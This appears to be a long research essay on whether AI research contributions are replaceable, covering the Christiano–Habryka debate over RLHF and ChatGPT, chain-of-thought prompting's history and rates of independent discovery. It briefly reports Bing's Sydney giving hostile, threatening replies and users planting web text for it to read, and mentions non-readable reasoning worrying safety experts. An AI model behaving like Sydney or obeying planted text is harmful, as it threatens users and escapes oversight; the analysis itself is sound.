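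People often contrast Christiano's few days with Habryka's months, but the two figures describe different changes to history:

| What is missing from the alternative history | Whose estimate | How much later powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | a few days |
| A 2–5% rise in AI investment for one year | Christiano | less than 1 week |
| A 2–5% rise in total AI investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
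| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| The part of ChatGPT's effect due to RLHF | calculated from Habryka's figures | at least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from Habryka's claim that RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. The only effect both men estimated was that of releasing ChatGPT, and the high end of Christiano's range is half the low end of Habryka's.

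### Why the effects don't have to add up to the total

Early in the exchange, Christiano argued that Habryka's method would give too much credit to too many causes. If ChatGPT was worth $10 billion, then the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things must each have been worth at least as much. Together, they would explain far more variation in AI investment than there was.

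Christiano later pointed out a mistake in this objection. The variances of the effects have to add up to the total variance, but the effects don't have to add up to the total variation. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a typical year is from the mean.

Suppose that each of 100 independent events is equally likely to raise or lower a year's investment by $10 billion. If all of them went the same way, investment would change by $1,000 billion, but in a typical year most of them cancel out. Because the events are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. A hundred causes can therefore each have a $10 billion effect even though investment typically varies by only $100 billion.

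This means that Habryka's own check on his estimate was too strict. He had guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, or $100–250 billion, and that the success of products explains half of this, or $50–125 billion. A $10 billion effect from ChatGPT would then be 8–20% of the products' share, which he found believable. But if $100–250 billion is the standard deviation and products explain half of the variance, the same effect accounts for only 0.3–2% of the variance that products explain. An effect of this size would fit easily within that variation, although this doesn't show that ChatGPT had one.

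The calculation assumes that the causes are independent, and sometimes they aren't. One commenter gave the example of two people who start a company that neither would have started without the other. The company would not exist without either of them, so their individual effects add up to twice its impact. RLHF and Google's reaction to ChatGPT may be connected in a similar way. If Google would not have invested the extra money had ChatGPT worked less well, or under different leaders, then the whole investment depended on both ChatGPT's quality and Google's leadership.

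### Would a simpler method have done?

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed real but modest differences. A commenter who had tested the older model in conversation was unimpressed by it, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two models, so neither observation isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

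The older model, text-davinci-002, also learned from people's ratings, and commenters on Christiano's piece disagreed about whether this already counted as a kind of reinforcement learning. If the safety team contributed the reinforcement learning step, text-davinci-002 was a substitute for that contribution. But if the contribution was to train language models on human ratings at all, text-davinci-002 was an application of it, and is little evidence of what would have happened without the team.

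Schulman's account partly supports Christiano. Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for fine-tuning. Schulman thought that they could have come fairly close if they had been able to fine-tune GPT-3.5, but that people would have had to correct the model's own answers and retrain it several times, a procedure that looks "a bit more like RL". He thought a single round of training on dialogues written by people would have fallen short, because it is hard to get a model to fit such data perfectly, even when the data is good. So Christiano's substitute might have worked, but it would have taken more effort than "supervised learning on good dialogs" suggests.

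Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, trains a model directly on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other, without RLHF's separate reward model or trial-and-error stage. Its success shows that a model can learn from human preferences without the full RLHF procedure. But the researchers derived it from the mathematics of RLHF, after ChatGPT had made the subject famous, so it's weak evidence that anyone would have found it by 2022 without the earlier research.

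### Sydney as a natural experiment

These comparisons all measure the quality of a model's typical answers. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot also cares about its worst answers, and one commenter suspected that RLHF makes a bigger difference to those. Microsoft may have tested this by accident when it launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile and threatening replies.

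In a comment on *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* (2023), the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without RLHF. He later wrote that this had been confirmed. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before launch that the system needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses.

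Habryka took Sydney as evidence for his side. He argued that if Microsoft had used the next best method and the product was not commercially viable, then RLHF had mattered a great deal. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. By 1 March, Microsoft was describing new modes for Bing that used models trained with RLHF.

Another participant in the discussion thought that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, and that supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers could have worked much better. For example, Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and the early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA did not. Neither of those models had used RLHF, so a company could avoid at least some of Sydney's faults without it. Sydney also read web pages during conversations, and some users planted text for it to find. ChatGPT did not face that kind of attack at launch.

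Microsoft's experience in other countries doesn't settle the matter either. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, without any complaints of this type. But the first version there used an older Microsoft model, and the company changed the system gradually. The trouble may have come with the newer model, or fewer people may have tried to provoke the older ones.

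Sydney is reasonable evidence that hasty supervised training was a poor substitute for RLHF in early 2023, but much weaker evidence about careful supervised training. Microsoft's later use of RLHF adds little, because by then the method was available and OpenAI knew how to apply it, so Microsoft had no reason to find out how far it could get without RLHF.

### Was anyone else about to do it?

*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists three prominent applications of the method: OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. Since these similar systems appeared at about the same time, they might look like a case of multiple discovery, in which several groups reach the same idea independently.

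DeepMind and Anthropic do not seem to have come to RLHF independently. Irving had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. Amodei, who had talked Christiano into using real human feedback, went on to co-found Anthropic. Habryka left Anthropic out of his comparison because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The use of RLHF at these companies shows that people who knew the method thought it worth using elsewhere, but not that the companies would have invented it.

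Christiano's best candidate for an independent replacement was Schulman, who also worked at OpenAI. Christiano argued that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Schulman gave Patel a similar account of his change of direction. But he was one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors, along with Christiano, Lowe and Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team. Habryka added that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI.

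Google's earlier chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, are better evidence of independent work. Schulman said they were good at conversation but suited mostly to entertainment, such as playing a character, rather than to tasks like improving a user's code. Google could probably have turned LaMDA into a practical assistant. Given Google's research, someone would likely have built a popular chatbot eventually, but they might not have trained it in the same way or released it by 2023.

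If others would have developed RLHF soon, Christiano's team also deserves less credit for advancing safety. He accepted that RLHF would have come sooner or later, but said that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem. He conceded, however, that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the research turned out to need. Safety researchers would therefore have lost less by waiting for others to develop RLHF than he had expected.

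### Three different dates

The dispute is about how much the early research sped up three separate things: the development of RLHF, public attention to language models, and the arrival of powerful AI.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka estimated how much earlier RLHF arrived because of the safety team's work, but it could have been several years. Without that team, another laboratory might have started on the method in early 2022, when models like GPT-3.5 became available, and taken two years to develop it. RLHF for language models would then have arrived in 2024 instead of 2019. Despite this five-year delay, ChatGPT and the public attention it drew would have come only a little over a year later than they did, even if no simpler method could have replaced RLHF.

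The delay in attention would have been even shorter if OpenAI had developed RLHF but not released ChatGPT. In 2023, Christiano told Patel in *Paul Christiano* that there was a reasonable chance GPT-4 would have drawn similar attention, or GPT-4.5 if GPT-4 had not. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. But drawing that attention with GPT-4 would also have depended on RLHF. According to Schulman, the first tuned versions of GPT-4 used OpenAI's full system for training models to follow instructions, and they still sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". Without RLHF, GPT-4 might also have been delayed, or might have behaved as badly as Sydney when it was released.

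The 15 weeks can also be used to check the estimates for powerful AI. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement and investment, then ChatGPT moved both forward by about 15 weeks. Christiano's estimate that powerful AI will arrive one to four weeks sooner is 7–27% of that shift, and Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks is between half and all of it. Habryka's estimate is hard to believe if only excitement and investment changed, because progress also depends on hardware and trained people, which take time to build up. It is easier to defend if GPT-4 alone would have made less of an impression, or if the race between Google and Microsoft permanently changed how fast companies are willing to go. Habryka said he worried most about the number of companies joining in, partly because he expected the involvement of large firms to make regulation harder.

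Earlier public attention to AI can also be useful. Christiano told Patel that the world was preparing for AI much faster than it had before ChatGPT, and that the later the public notices, the less time is left before AI becomes dangerous. He still thought the attention around ChatGPT was probably harmful on balance, but much less harmful than speeding up AI in general. If ChatGPT brought public attention forward by 15 weeks and powerful AI by one to four, it added 11 to 14 weeks to the time between them. With Habryka's estimate, the change is between seven weeks gained and one week lost.

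## What must be true for someone else to supply the same thing soon?

The existence of rich competitors isn't enough to make a project replaceable. Before another group can publish something like the repair team's training method, people there have to think of it, decide that it is worth the trouble and get it to work, all without the repair team's help. The replacement claim, and the conclusion that an early start therefore makes no difference, depend on six assumptions. Each of them could turn out to be false:

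- Other people can see the opportunity. This is doubtful if the repair team describes its idea to ten researchers who train large models and most of them predict that it will fail.
- They have a reason to pursue it. This is false if those researchers like the idea but no laboratory will make room for it, say because it helps only with a kind of model that no company sells.
- They have the skill, data and computing power. This is false if the method depends on something that only the repair team has, such as a private collection of software flaws and their repairs.
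- Their version would be as good. A side-by-side test can refute this. If the rival method saves 1% of the computation instead of 2%, it replaces only half of the contribution.
- They are not waiting for the project, copying it or hiring from it. This is false if the supposed rivals built on the team's drafts, employ its former staff or put off their own work until the team published. Anthropic's and DeepMind's early use of human feedback fails this test.
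- The people whom the project's success sets free don't speed up something else. This is false if a laboratory drops its own version when the repair team publishes, and its researchers move on to another way of improving general models.

If the assumption about freed researchers is false, it may still be true that others would have found the method, but it no longer follows that an early start makes no difference.

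It also helps to ask why nobody had the idea before. *Novelty Requires Explanation*, an essay by the developer of the software-testing tool Hypothesis, lists some common answers. Few people may work on the problem, the discovery that made the idea possible may be recent, the solution may need knowledge from another field, or the first attempts may look hopeless.

These answers imply different lead times. If the idea builds on last month's discovery, other people have hardly had time to find it and probably will soon. If the first attempts look hopeless, the next person may take many years. The essay's author guesses that 100 to 200 people work on the style of testing that Hypothesis uses, and that one of them could have invented its design at any point over about 20 years. But a slightly simpler design fails on even the easiest benchmark, so anyone who tried that first would probably have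 given up.

### What a large budget does and doesn't buy

Money is most useful for acquiring skill, data and computing power. A frontier laboratory can hire specialists and test an idea on models the repair team could never afford to train, so its version may well be better than the team's. Large budgets also give laboratories a reason to look for savings.

Money helps less with noticing an opportunity that nobody has thought of, but it can pay for more teams to try in parallel. Suppose 100 teams each have a 2% chance of finding the repair team's method in a given year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. With 200 teams, it is 98%.

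But managers mostly fund research they have already planned, and researchers at different companies read the same papers and share many opinions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole field wrongly believes this type of method stops working in large models, in which case nobody will try it. The probability of a discovery then falls to 43% with 100 teams and 49% with 200. Adding more teams cannot raise it above 50% unless some of them doubt the shared belief.

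The field's reaction to GPT-3 suggests that such shared opinions can matter. Gwern Branwen writes in *Scaling hypothesis* that OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 to "remarkably little interest from researchers". He was an early believer in larger models and was arguing against the sceptics, so he isn't a neutral source. Still, many well-funded groups could read the GPT-3 paper, and by his account few of them saw much in it.

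A large budget can even make some of the assumptions less likely to hold. A rich laboratory can more easily hire the repair team's staff, and the similar method it then produces may look like independent work. If the repair team's success saves time for researchers at such a laboratory, they can also do more with that time than researchers with less computing power.

### The dispute over efficient markets

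Conjecture argued in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that one cannot generally assume somebody else would eventually have developed the same idea. It thought machine learning in early 2023 was not yet an efficient market in ideas, because the field had few leading researchers and little history of commercial pressure. It accepted, however, that somebody might eventually have developed "something as low hanging as RLHF".

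In the comments, Conjecture extended the argument from single ideas to the direction of the whole field. It thought researchers had settled on training ever larger general-purpose language models because GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to scale. Otherwise, they might have continued with symbolic systems, or with small networks that each solve part of a problem. Scientists often don't take the best available path, so scaling's success doesn't prove that somebody else would soon have committed to it.

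This argument is stronger for some contributions than for others. Once thousands of people are trying to make large language models cheaper to train, somebody else will probably find a 2% saving. It is much less clear that somebody else would have started the scaling effort at the same time.

Paul Christiano's reply was about obvious ideas that don't take long to develop. He argued that "don't think of chain of thought" is a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because people will quickly fix the omission later and may even go straight to a more sophisticated version. His argument requires only that researchers notice an easy trick once their models are good enough to benefit from it, not that the market is efficient.

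People usually call an idea obvious only after someone has published it. A fairer test is to find an idea that was easy to try and measure how long it went unused after it became useful. Both sides in the exchange cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps.

### What happened with chain-of-thought prompting

Conjecture claimed that people around AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-2 and later GPT-3, had the idea a few years before everyone else. Christiano replied that people inside the labs had discussed it many times, and that it is "just the thing you try" when you want a model to do math.

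The technique works because a language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. A long multiplication doesn't fit, but each of its steps might, and the model can use what it has already written as scratch paper. Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple formula for the effect. A model that gets each step right with probability P solves an n-step problem with probability Pⁿ. If the problems have five steps, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 95% of them, and one that does so 90% of the time solves 59%. At 60% per step, a model solves only 8%, so writing out the steps does little for a weak model.

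GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, but it often succeeded if the user set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem. According to Branwen, players of AI Dungeon and early users of OpenAI's programming interface found this trick in July 2020. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, a later retelling, credits anonymous posters on the message board 4chan and dates their posts to late 2020. July seems more likely, because that month *GPT-3, etc* (2020), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, included a reader's email about players using the game to talk to GPT-3 about other things.

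In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* described prompts that make a model break a problem into parts before giving a verdict. It credited a Twitter user who had done this through AI Dungeon, and reported that such techniques had mostly spread on blogs and social media. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a Google paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues, gave the technique its usual name.

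Google's paper therefore came about 18 months after the players' discovery, not a few years. Conjecture also said that somebody had kept the idea from spreading, which is hard to reconcile with a blog post in the first month and a paper in the eighth. Anyone at a laboratory who was curious about GPT-3 could have read about it.

### Which assumptions held?

The technique's history is good evidence that other people could see the opportunity. Users found it within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, and Branwen writes that EleutherAI and several academic groups rediscovered it. Some researchers were already close. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 paper that trained models from scratch to write out intermediate steps, and to a 2021 paper that fine-tuned an existing model to do something similar. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds the "scratchpads"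 of Nye and colleagues, who had models write down intermediate computations, especially for computer programs. The 2017 work is older than GPT-3, so Christiano was right that the idea didn't begin with AI Dungeon. The players discovered that a large enough model would do this without extra training.

It is harder to tell whether all these groups worked independently. The Google paper doesn't credit AI Dungeon. A later revision cites Reynolds and McDonell, but only for the observation that results vary with the choice of examples. The Google team may have read about the players' experiments in Reynolds and McDonell's paper, or may have added the citation after finishing its own work.

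Most people lacked the computing power. Wei and colleagues found that the technique helped only models with about 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but access was limited. In June 2021, Branwen's *GPT-3* still advised readers to wait for access to OpenAI's interface or use EleutherAI's free GPT-J, which was far smaller. A researcher who tried the technique on GPT-J would probably have concluded it didn't work.

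This is a problem for Christiano's account of the timing, which ties the technique's popularity to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A good enough model already existed in 2020. Andy Matuschak points out in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came 19 months before Google's, so for a year and a half researchers underestimated what a released model could do. In Christiano's defence, the version of GPT-3 that Google tested was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since trained on highly rated answers, and the original might have gained less from the technique.

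The early version was also not as good. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes how Zachary Robertson used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list by talking it through the procedure. He wrote in the comments that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that he had almost quit several times. A reader who pasted in a similar question got a much less impressive answer.

Anyone with a large model could use Google's version. The researchers wrote eight worked examples and put them in front of each new question. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Different people then wrote out the steps in their own words, and each set of examples still beat ordinary prompting by a large margin. To test other explanations for the improvement, the team had the model print a row of dots before its answer, to give it more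 computation, and separately tried putting the reasoning after the answer, but neither change helped. A lab deciding whether to adopt the technique would learn much more from these results than from a conversation in a game.

A still simpler version took even longer to appear. Later in 2022, researchers reported that just adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised a 175-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. *Impact of "Let's think step by step" is all you need* discusses this result. Anyone with access to a suitable model could have tried this in a minute. That so many interested people missed it supports Conjecture's warning that ideas are less obvious beforehand than they look afterwards.

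### Did the delay matter?

In early 2023, Christiano asked what significant gain had come from training models to write out their reasoning, since he didn't think ChatGPT used the technique. Conjecture cited PaLM. Later events support Conjecture on the technique's importance. Branwen writes that training on such reasoning had become standard by 2023 and produced large gains. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that models specially trained to reason were still new in 2024, and that one from OpenAI solved a famous open math problem in May 2026.

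However, an important technique can arrive late without delaying everything that depends on it. Reasoning models appeared more than two years after Google's paper. Knowing the prompting trick in 2020 would have changed little if reasoning models depended mainly on better underlying models and training methods. But if researchers needed those years to learn from written reasoning, an earlier start could have brought reasoning models forward by months.

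Multiplying the speed-up by the lead time again gives a rough estimate of the effect on AI research in general. If a technique made all AI research 1% faster, an 18-month delay would have set later milestones back by about five days. Even 1% seems high for 2020 and 2021, when few people had a model large enough to benefit. So Christiano's view that the delay hardly mattered is plausible for the direct effect, but the calculation leaves out the investment that more impressive models might have attracted.

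So the critics were right that other people find such an idea quickly, and Conjecture was right that laboratories can be slow to take it up. We need research on other discoveries to know how typical these intervals are.

### More competition and less publication

By 2026, Conjecture's description of the market was out of date. Frontier laboratories now fund far more researchers than worked on large language models in 2020. They are also under clear commercial pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*, a newsletter from October 2026, reports that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and that Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon only two weeks after its previous model.

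Today, a laboratory would probably test an inexpensive technique for improving reasoning in less than 18 months, because several companies compete on reasoning and employ people to look for such techniques. This competition helps less when an idea doesn't fit any company's plans. A team with a release due in two weeks has little time for a method from an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, even if it has plenty of money.

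Companies also have more reason to keep their results secret. When Google published its chain-of-thought paper, every other laboratory could use the method at once. If Google had kept it private, each would have had to find it separately, hire someone who knew it or work it out from Google's products. Having more researchers means that somebody has an idea sooner, but secrecy delays its spread, so the answer to "would it have happened anyway?" may differ between laboratories.

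### Judging replaceability from outside

Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether someone else will soon supply the same thing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model depart from the usual step-by-step reasoning. The report came out two days before OpenAI began to release the model. A small team working on the same technique that summer could not have known that OpenAI's next model already used it.

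Outsiders can sometimes infer what a lab has done from its products. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a 2025 study by Maini, who benchmarked OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025 to trace the rise of reasoning data in their training. This works only after a release, but the repair team won't have seen the next generation of models when it decides whether to publish.

A laboratory's silence is also no longer strong evidence that it lacks a method. Suppose the repair team initially sees a 50% chance that the leading laboratory already has its training method. If laboratories publish 80% of such methods and this one has published nothing, the chance falls to 17%. If they publish only 10%, it falls to just 47%, and the expected value of the team's contribution to that laboratory is 53% of 2.7 days, or about 1.4 days.

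The assumption that a laboratory already has the idea is also convenient for a team that wants to publish, and hardly anyone can prove it wrong. Testimony from insiders is some help. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until the start of 2021, so he was in a good position to know whether people there had discussed chain-of-thought reasoning. Conjecture said it had heard its own version from several sources. But readers could not check the private part of either account, so only the public record of dates and experiments could show them that "a few years" was too long.

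Even if the team were sure that one laboratory already had the method, it would still need to know which one. If only the leader has it, publishing helps the others catch up. That doesn't directly improve the most capable model, though the leader may release its next model sooner if its rivals are closer. If a follower has the method and the leader doesn't, publishing can still advance the frontier by nearly the full 2.7 days.

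## How often do others reach the same idea, and after how long?

Researchers have tried to count independent discoveries across whole fields, beyond single cases like chain-of-thought prompting. Their estimates range from about one patent application in 5,000 to more than a third of famous inventions, and much of the difference comes from which ideas they chose to count. Ideas that look valuable in advance attract many people, but most others have only one discoverer. Even where rivals are common, the next one usually arrives months or years later, which weakens any claim that somebody else would have done the same thing within weeks.

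### Famous twins

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Well-known examples include calculus, developed by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, proposed by Darwin and Wallace. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such cases. He argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

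Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable depends on how much attention scientists give a problem, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he pointed out that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two groups, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

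A list of twins also can't show how common twins are, because it leaves out discoveries that had only one discoverer. Critics of the 1922 list said it was vague about what counts as the same idea. Twins that caused famous disputes are also easier to find than those that didn't. Of the 36 cases from before 1700 in Merton's collection, 92% had led to strenuous fights over priority, compared with 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton thought scientists might be getting used to having rivals. Another possibility is that seventeenth-century twins were recorded only if someone fought over them.

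Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, avoided part of this problem in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by starting from a list others had made for a different purpose. He took about 190 inventions dating from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other efforts to invent each one. For 105 (55%), someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72 (38%), at least two efforts had succeeded or come close. The rates varied little between decades or between kinds of invention.

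Potter tried to exclude copies. Thomas Hancock, for example, began working on vulcanised rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's and working out how it was made. Historical records often don't show who knew what, so Potter probably missed some copies.

Even so, his count is well below the legal scholar Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors at about the same time. Potter found no rival effort of any kind for 85 of his 190 inventions. He also set no limit on the time between rival efforts. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office by a few hours, and the two inventors of the jet engine first ran their machines about a year apart. But Potter also counts the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948, because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea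 in 1926, though he probably never built it. The 38% is therefore the share of famous inventions that had a successful or nearly successful rival at some point, and can't be read as a yearly chance.

### Ordinary research has far fewer twins

*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, collects studies that start from a whole population of ideas. The oldest it describes is Warren Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of the respondents, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

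In the same survey, 63% of the scientists said it had happened to them at least once. The two figures are consistent, because a scientist who starts 40 projects in a career, each with a 2.5% chance of losing the race, has a 64% chance of losing at least one. So most of these scientists have been beaten by a rival at some point, although it rarely happens to any particular idea.

Structural biology allows a more direct count. Researchers who work out a protein's structure normally submit it to a shared database, which keeps the structure confidential until they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records for 1999–2017 to find teams that had been working on closely related proteins without seeing each other's results. They found such teams for 2.9% of proteins.

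A study of evolutionary medicine found 3,488 technical words that were new to the field between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers used. In 5.6% of cases, more than one paper introduced the same word in the same year. This figure is probably too high, because one author may have written several of the papers. Clancy thinks 2–3% is plausible here as well.

Other methods give much lower rates. Michaël Bikard looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite in the same brackets, which usually means that the two papers share the credit for a discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs among PubMed's 29.3 million biomedical papers, so fewer than one paper in a thousand has a twin by this measure. But his method misses an unknown number of pairs, because it can only find those that other researchers have cited several times and whose citing papers are available in full. In *Innovation Plucked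 from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge), Bikard lets users of the data decide how similar two papers must be, based on their wording, their publication dates and whether a journal printed them back to back.

Patent conflicts produce the lowest rate. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, even if somebody else had applied earlier, so the patent office sometimes had to decide which of two applicants was first. It issued 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from the relevant years, which gives 0.02%. This count leaves out conflicts that never reached a decision.

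In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) analysed 36,113 papers submitted to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2025. Simultaneous discoveries look rare there too. But AI researchers post drafts online months before a conference publishes them, so when two groups are working on the same idea, the slower one will often see the faster one's draft and cite it. The citation then makes parallel work look like follow-up work. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes the same problem in a common measure of scientific influence, which treats papers that cite both discoveries as evidence that neither broke with earlier work. Citation records may therefore hide many simultaneous discoveries in AI.

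### Ideas that people know will be big

Clancy concludes that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people expect to be important, and uncommon for the rest. The protein records provide the best evidence. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only information that scientists had before they started, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More groups worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins with a single discoverer.

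In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race at some point, even after allowing for how much they had published. Similarly, in the patent records, patents that were valuable by several measures were more likely to block someone else's later application.

This explains most of the gap between Potter's 38% and the 2–3% in ordinary research, since his list contains only inventions that changed history. It also fits a finding in *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). Merton's model implied that the number of people who independently make a discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when every discovery has the same expected number of discoverers. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail in four datasets, where most multiple discoveries have few discoverers and a small number have very many. We would expect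 this if some problems attract far more people than others.

Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but their data don't fully support this. Two of the four datasets contain only breakthroughs that more than one person or team is known to have made, so they can't show how many were made only once. In their own dataset, they treat papers as equivalent if they displaced the same older work, even though such papers may not be substitutes for each other. For example, Church's and Turing's papers both displaced Gödel's work on the limits of proof.

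Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people are looking for them, so if one researcher gives up, decades may pass before another tries. Potter's count is some evidence against this, because his list includes inventions that nobody recognised as important at the time, and the overall rate of twins is still high. But he didn't separate those inventions from the others, and he calls the evidence weak.

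It is hard to tell whether, or how soon, others would have found the hypothetical repair team's training method. Many people are looking for savings of this kind, but they may not be looking where the team looked. Counts of independent discoveries of the same idea also miss substitutes, such as a different method that would have made the team's unnecessary.

### What publication hides

To measure a lead time, one would need to know when the second discoverer would have reached the idea if the first had never published. We can't learn this from any of these counts, because publication usually stops the second discoverer. Scientists get little credit for a result that is already in print, and inventors can't patent something that somebody else has patented, so both have good reason to check before they start and to drop the project if they find a match. A count of twins therefore includes only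 the rivals who finished before they learned of the first discovery.

From 2000, the US patent office generally disclosed applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Researchers compared applicants just before and just after the change and found that earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. So at least some people had been reinventing things because they couldn't know that somebody else had already applied.

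Clancy also roughly estimated how often inventions are reinvented over longer periods. About 14% of US patents issued from 1999 to 2007 were later used to reject someone else's application as not new. Perhaps 57% of such rejections were serious enough to defeat the application, which gives an estimate of at most 8% of patents reinvented over about a decade. He hesitates to put much weight on this estimate because it leaves out inventors who searched the records and gave up, and includes people who knew about the earlier patent and tried to get around it.

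Wars have occasionally cut scientists off from one another for longer. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to the other side's work fell 85% from its pre-war level. Judging by the titles of their papers, the two sides' research became less similar each year until the war ended. If most discoveries were inevitable, both sides should have kept making the same ones in parallel.

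The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for decades. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, said that one problem had stumped him for 20 years and that he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became easily available, the number of papers by American mathematicians and the citations to them didn't change much. The most important ideas may already have crossed the border, or Americans may have found them independently. Isolation also reduces the shared knowledge that leads people to the same idea, so these episodes may exaggerate how long a rival would take to reach an idea if one project were missing from a connected field.

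Lists of famous cases make twins look too common, while publication makes them look too rare. Nobody has measured either of these two main biases well enough to correct for it, so any estimate of the rediscovery rate for a particular idea is partly a judgement.

### From a yearly chance to a waiting time

A rediscovery rate is the chance per year that someone else independently reaches the same idea. If this chance is p and stays constant, the probability that nobody has reached the idea after t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. The median wait is the time at which this probability falls to one half:

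median wait = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) years

| Chance of a rival per year | Median wait | Chance of a rival within a month | Chance of no rival after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 years | 0.2% | 88% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 0.9% | 59% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 1.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.6% | 3% |
| 75% | 6 months | 11% | 0.1% |

In a similar calculation, Clancy starts with a 2–3% chance that someone else publishes first while a project is under way. If the project takes a year, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is 54–67%. If it takes two years, that chance rises to 74–82%, because the same risk is spread over a longer period. For an important idea that others have a 10% chance of publishing each year, the chance is only 12%. He would call such an idea fairly safe from being lost, but the median wait for someone else to publish it is still more than six years.

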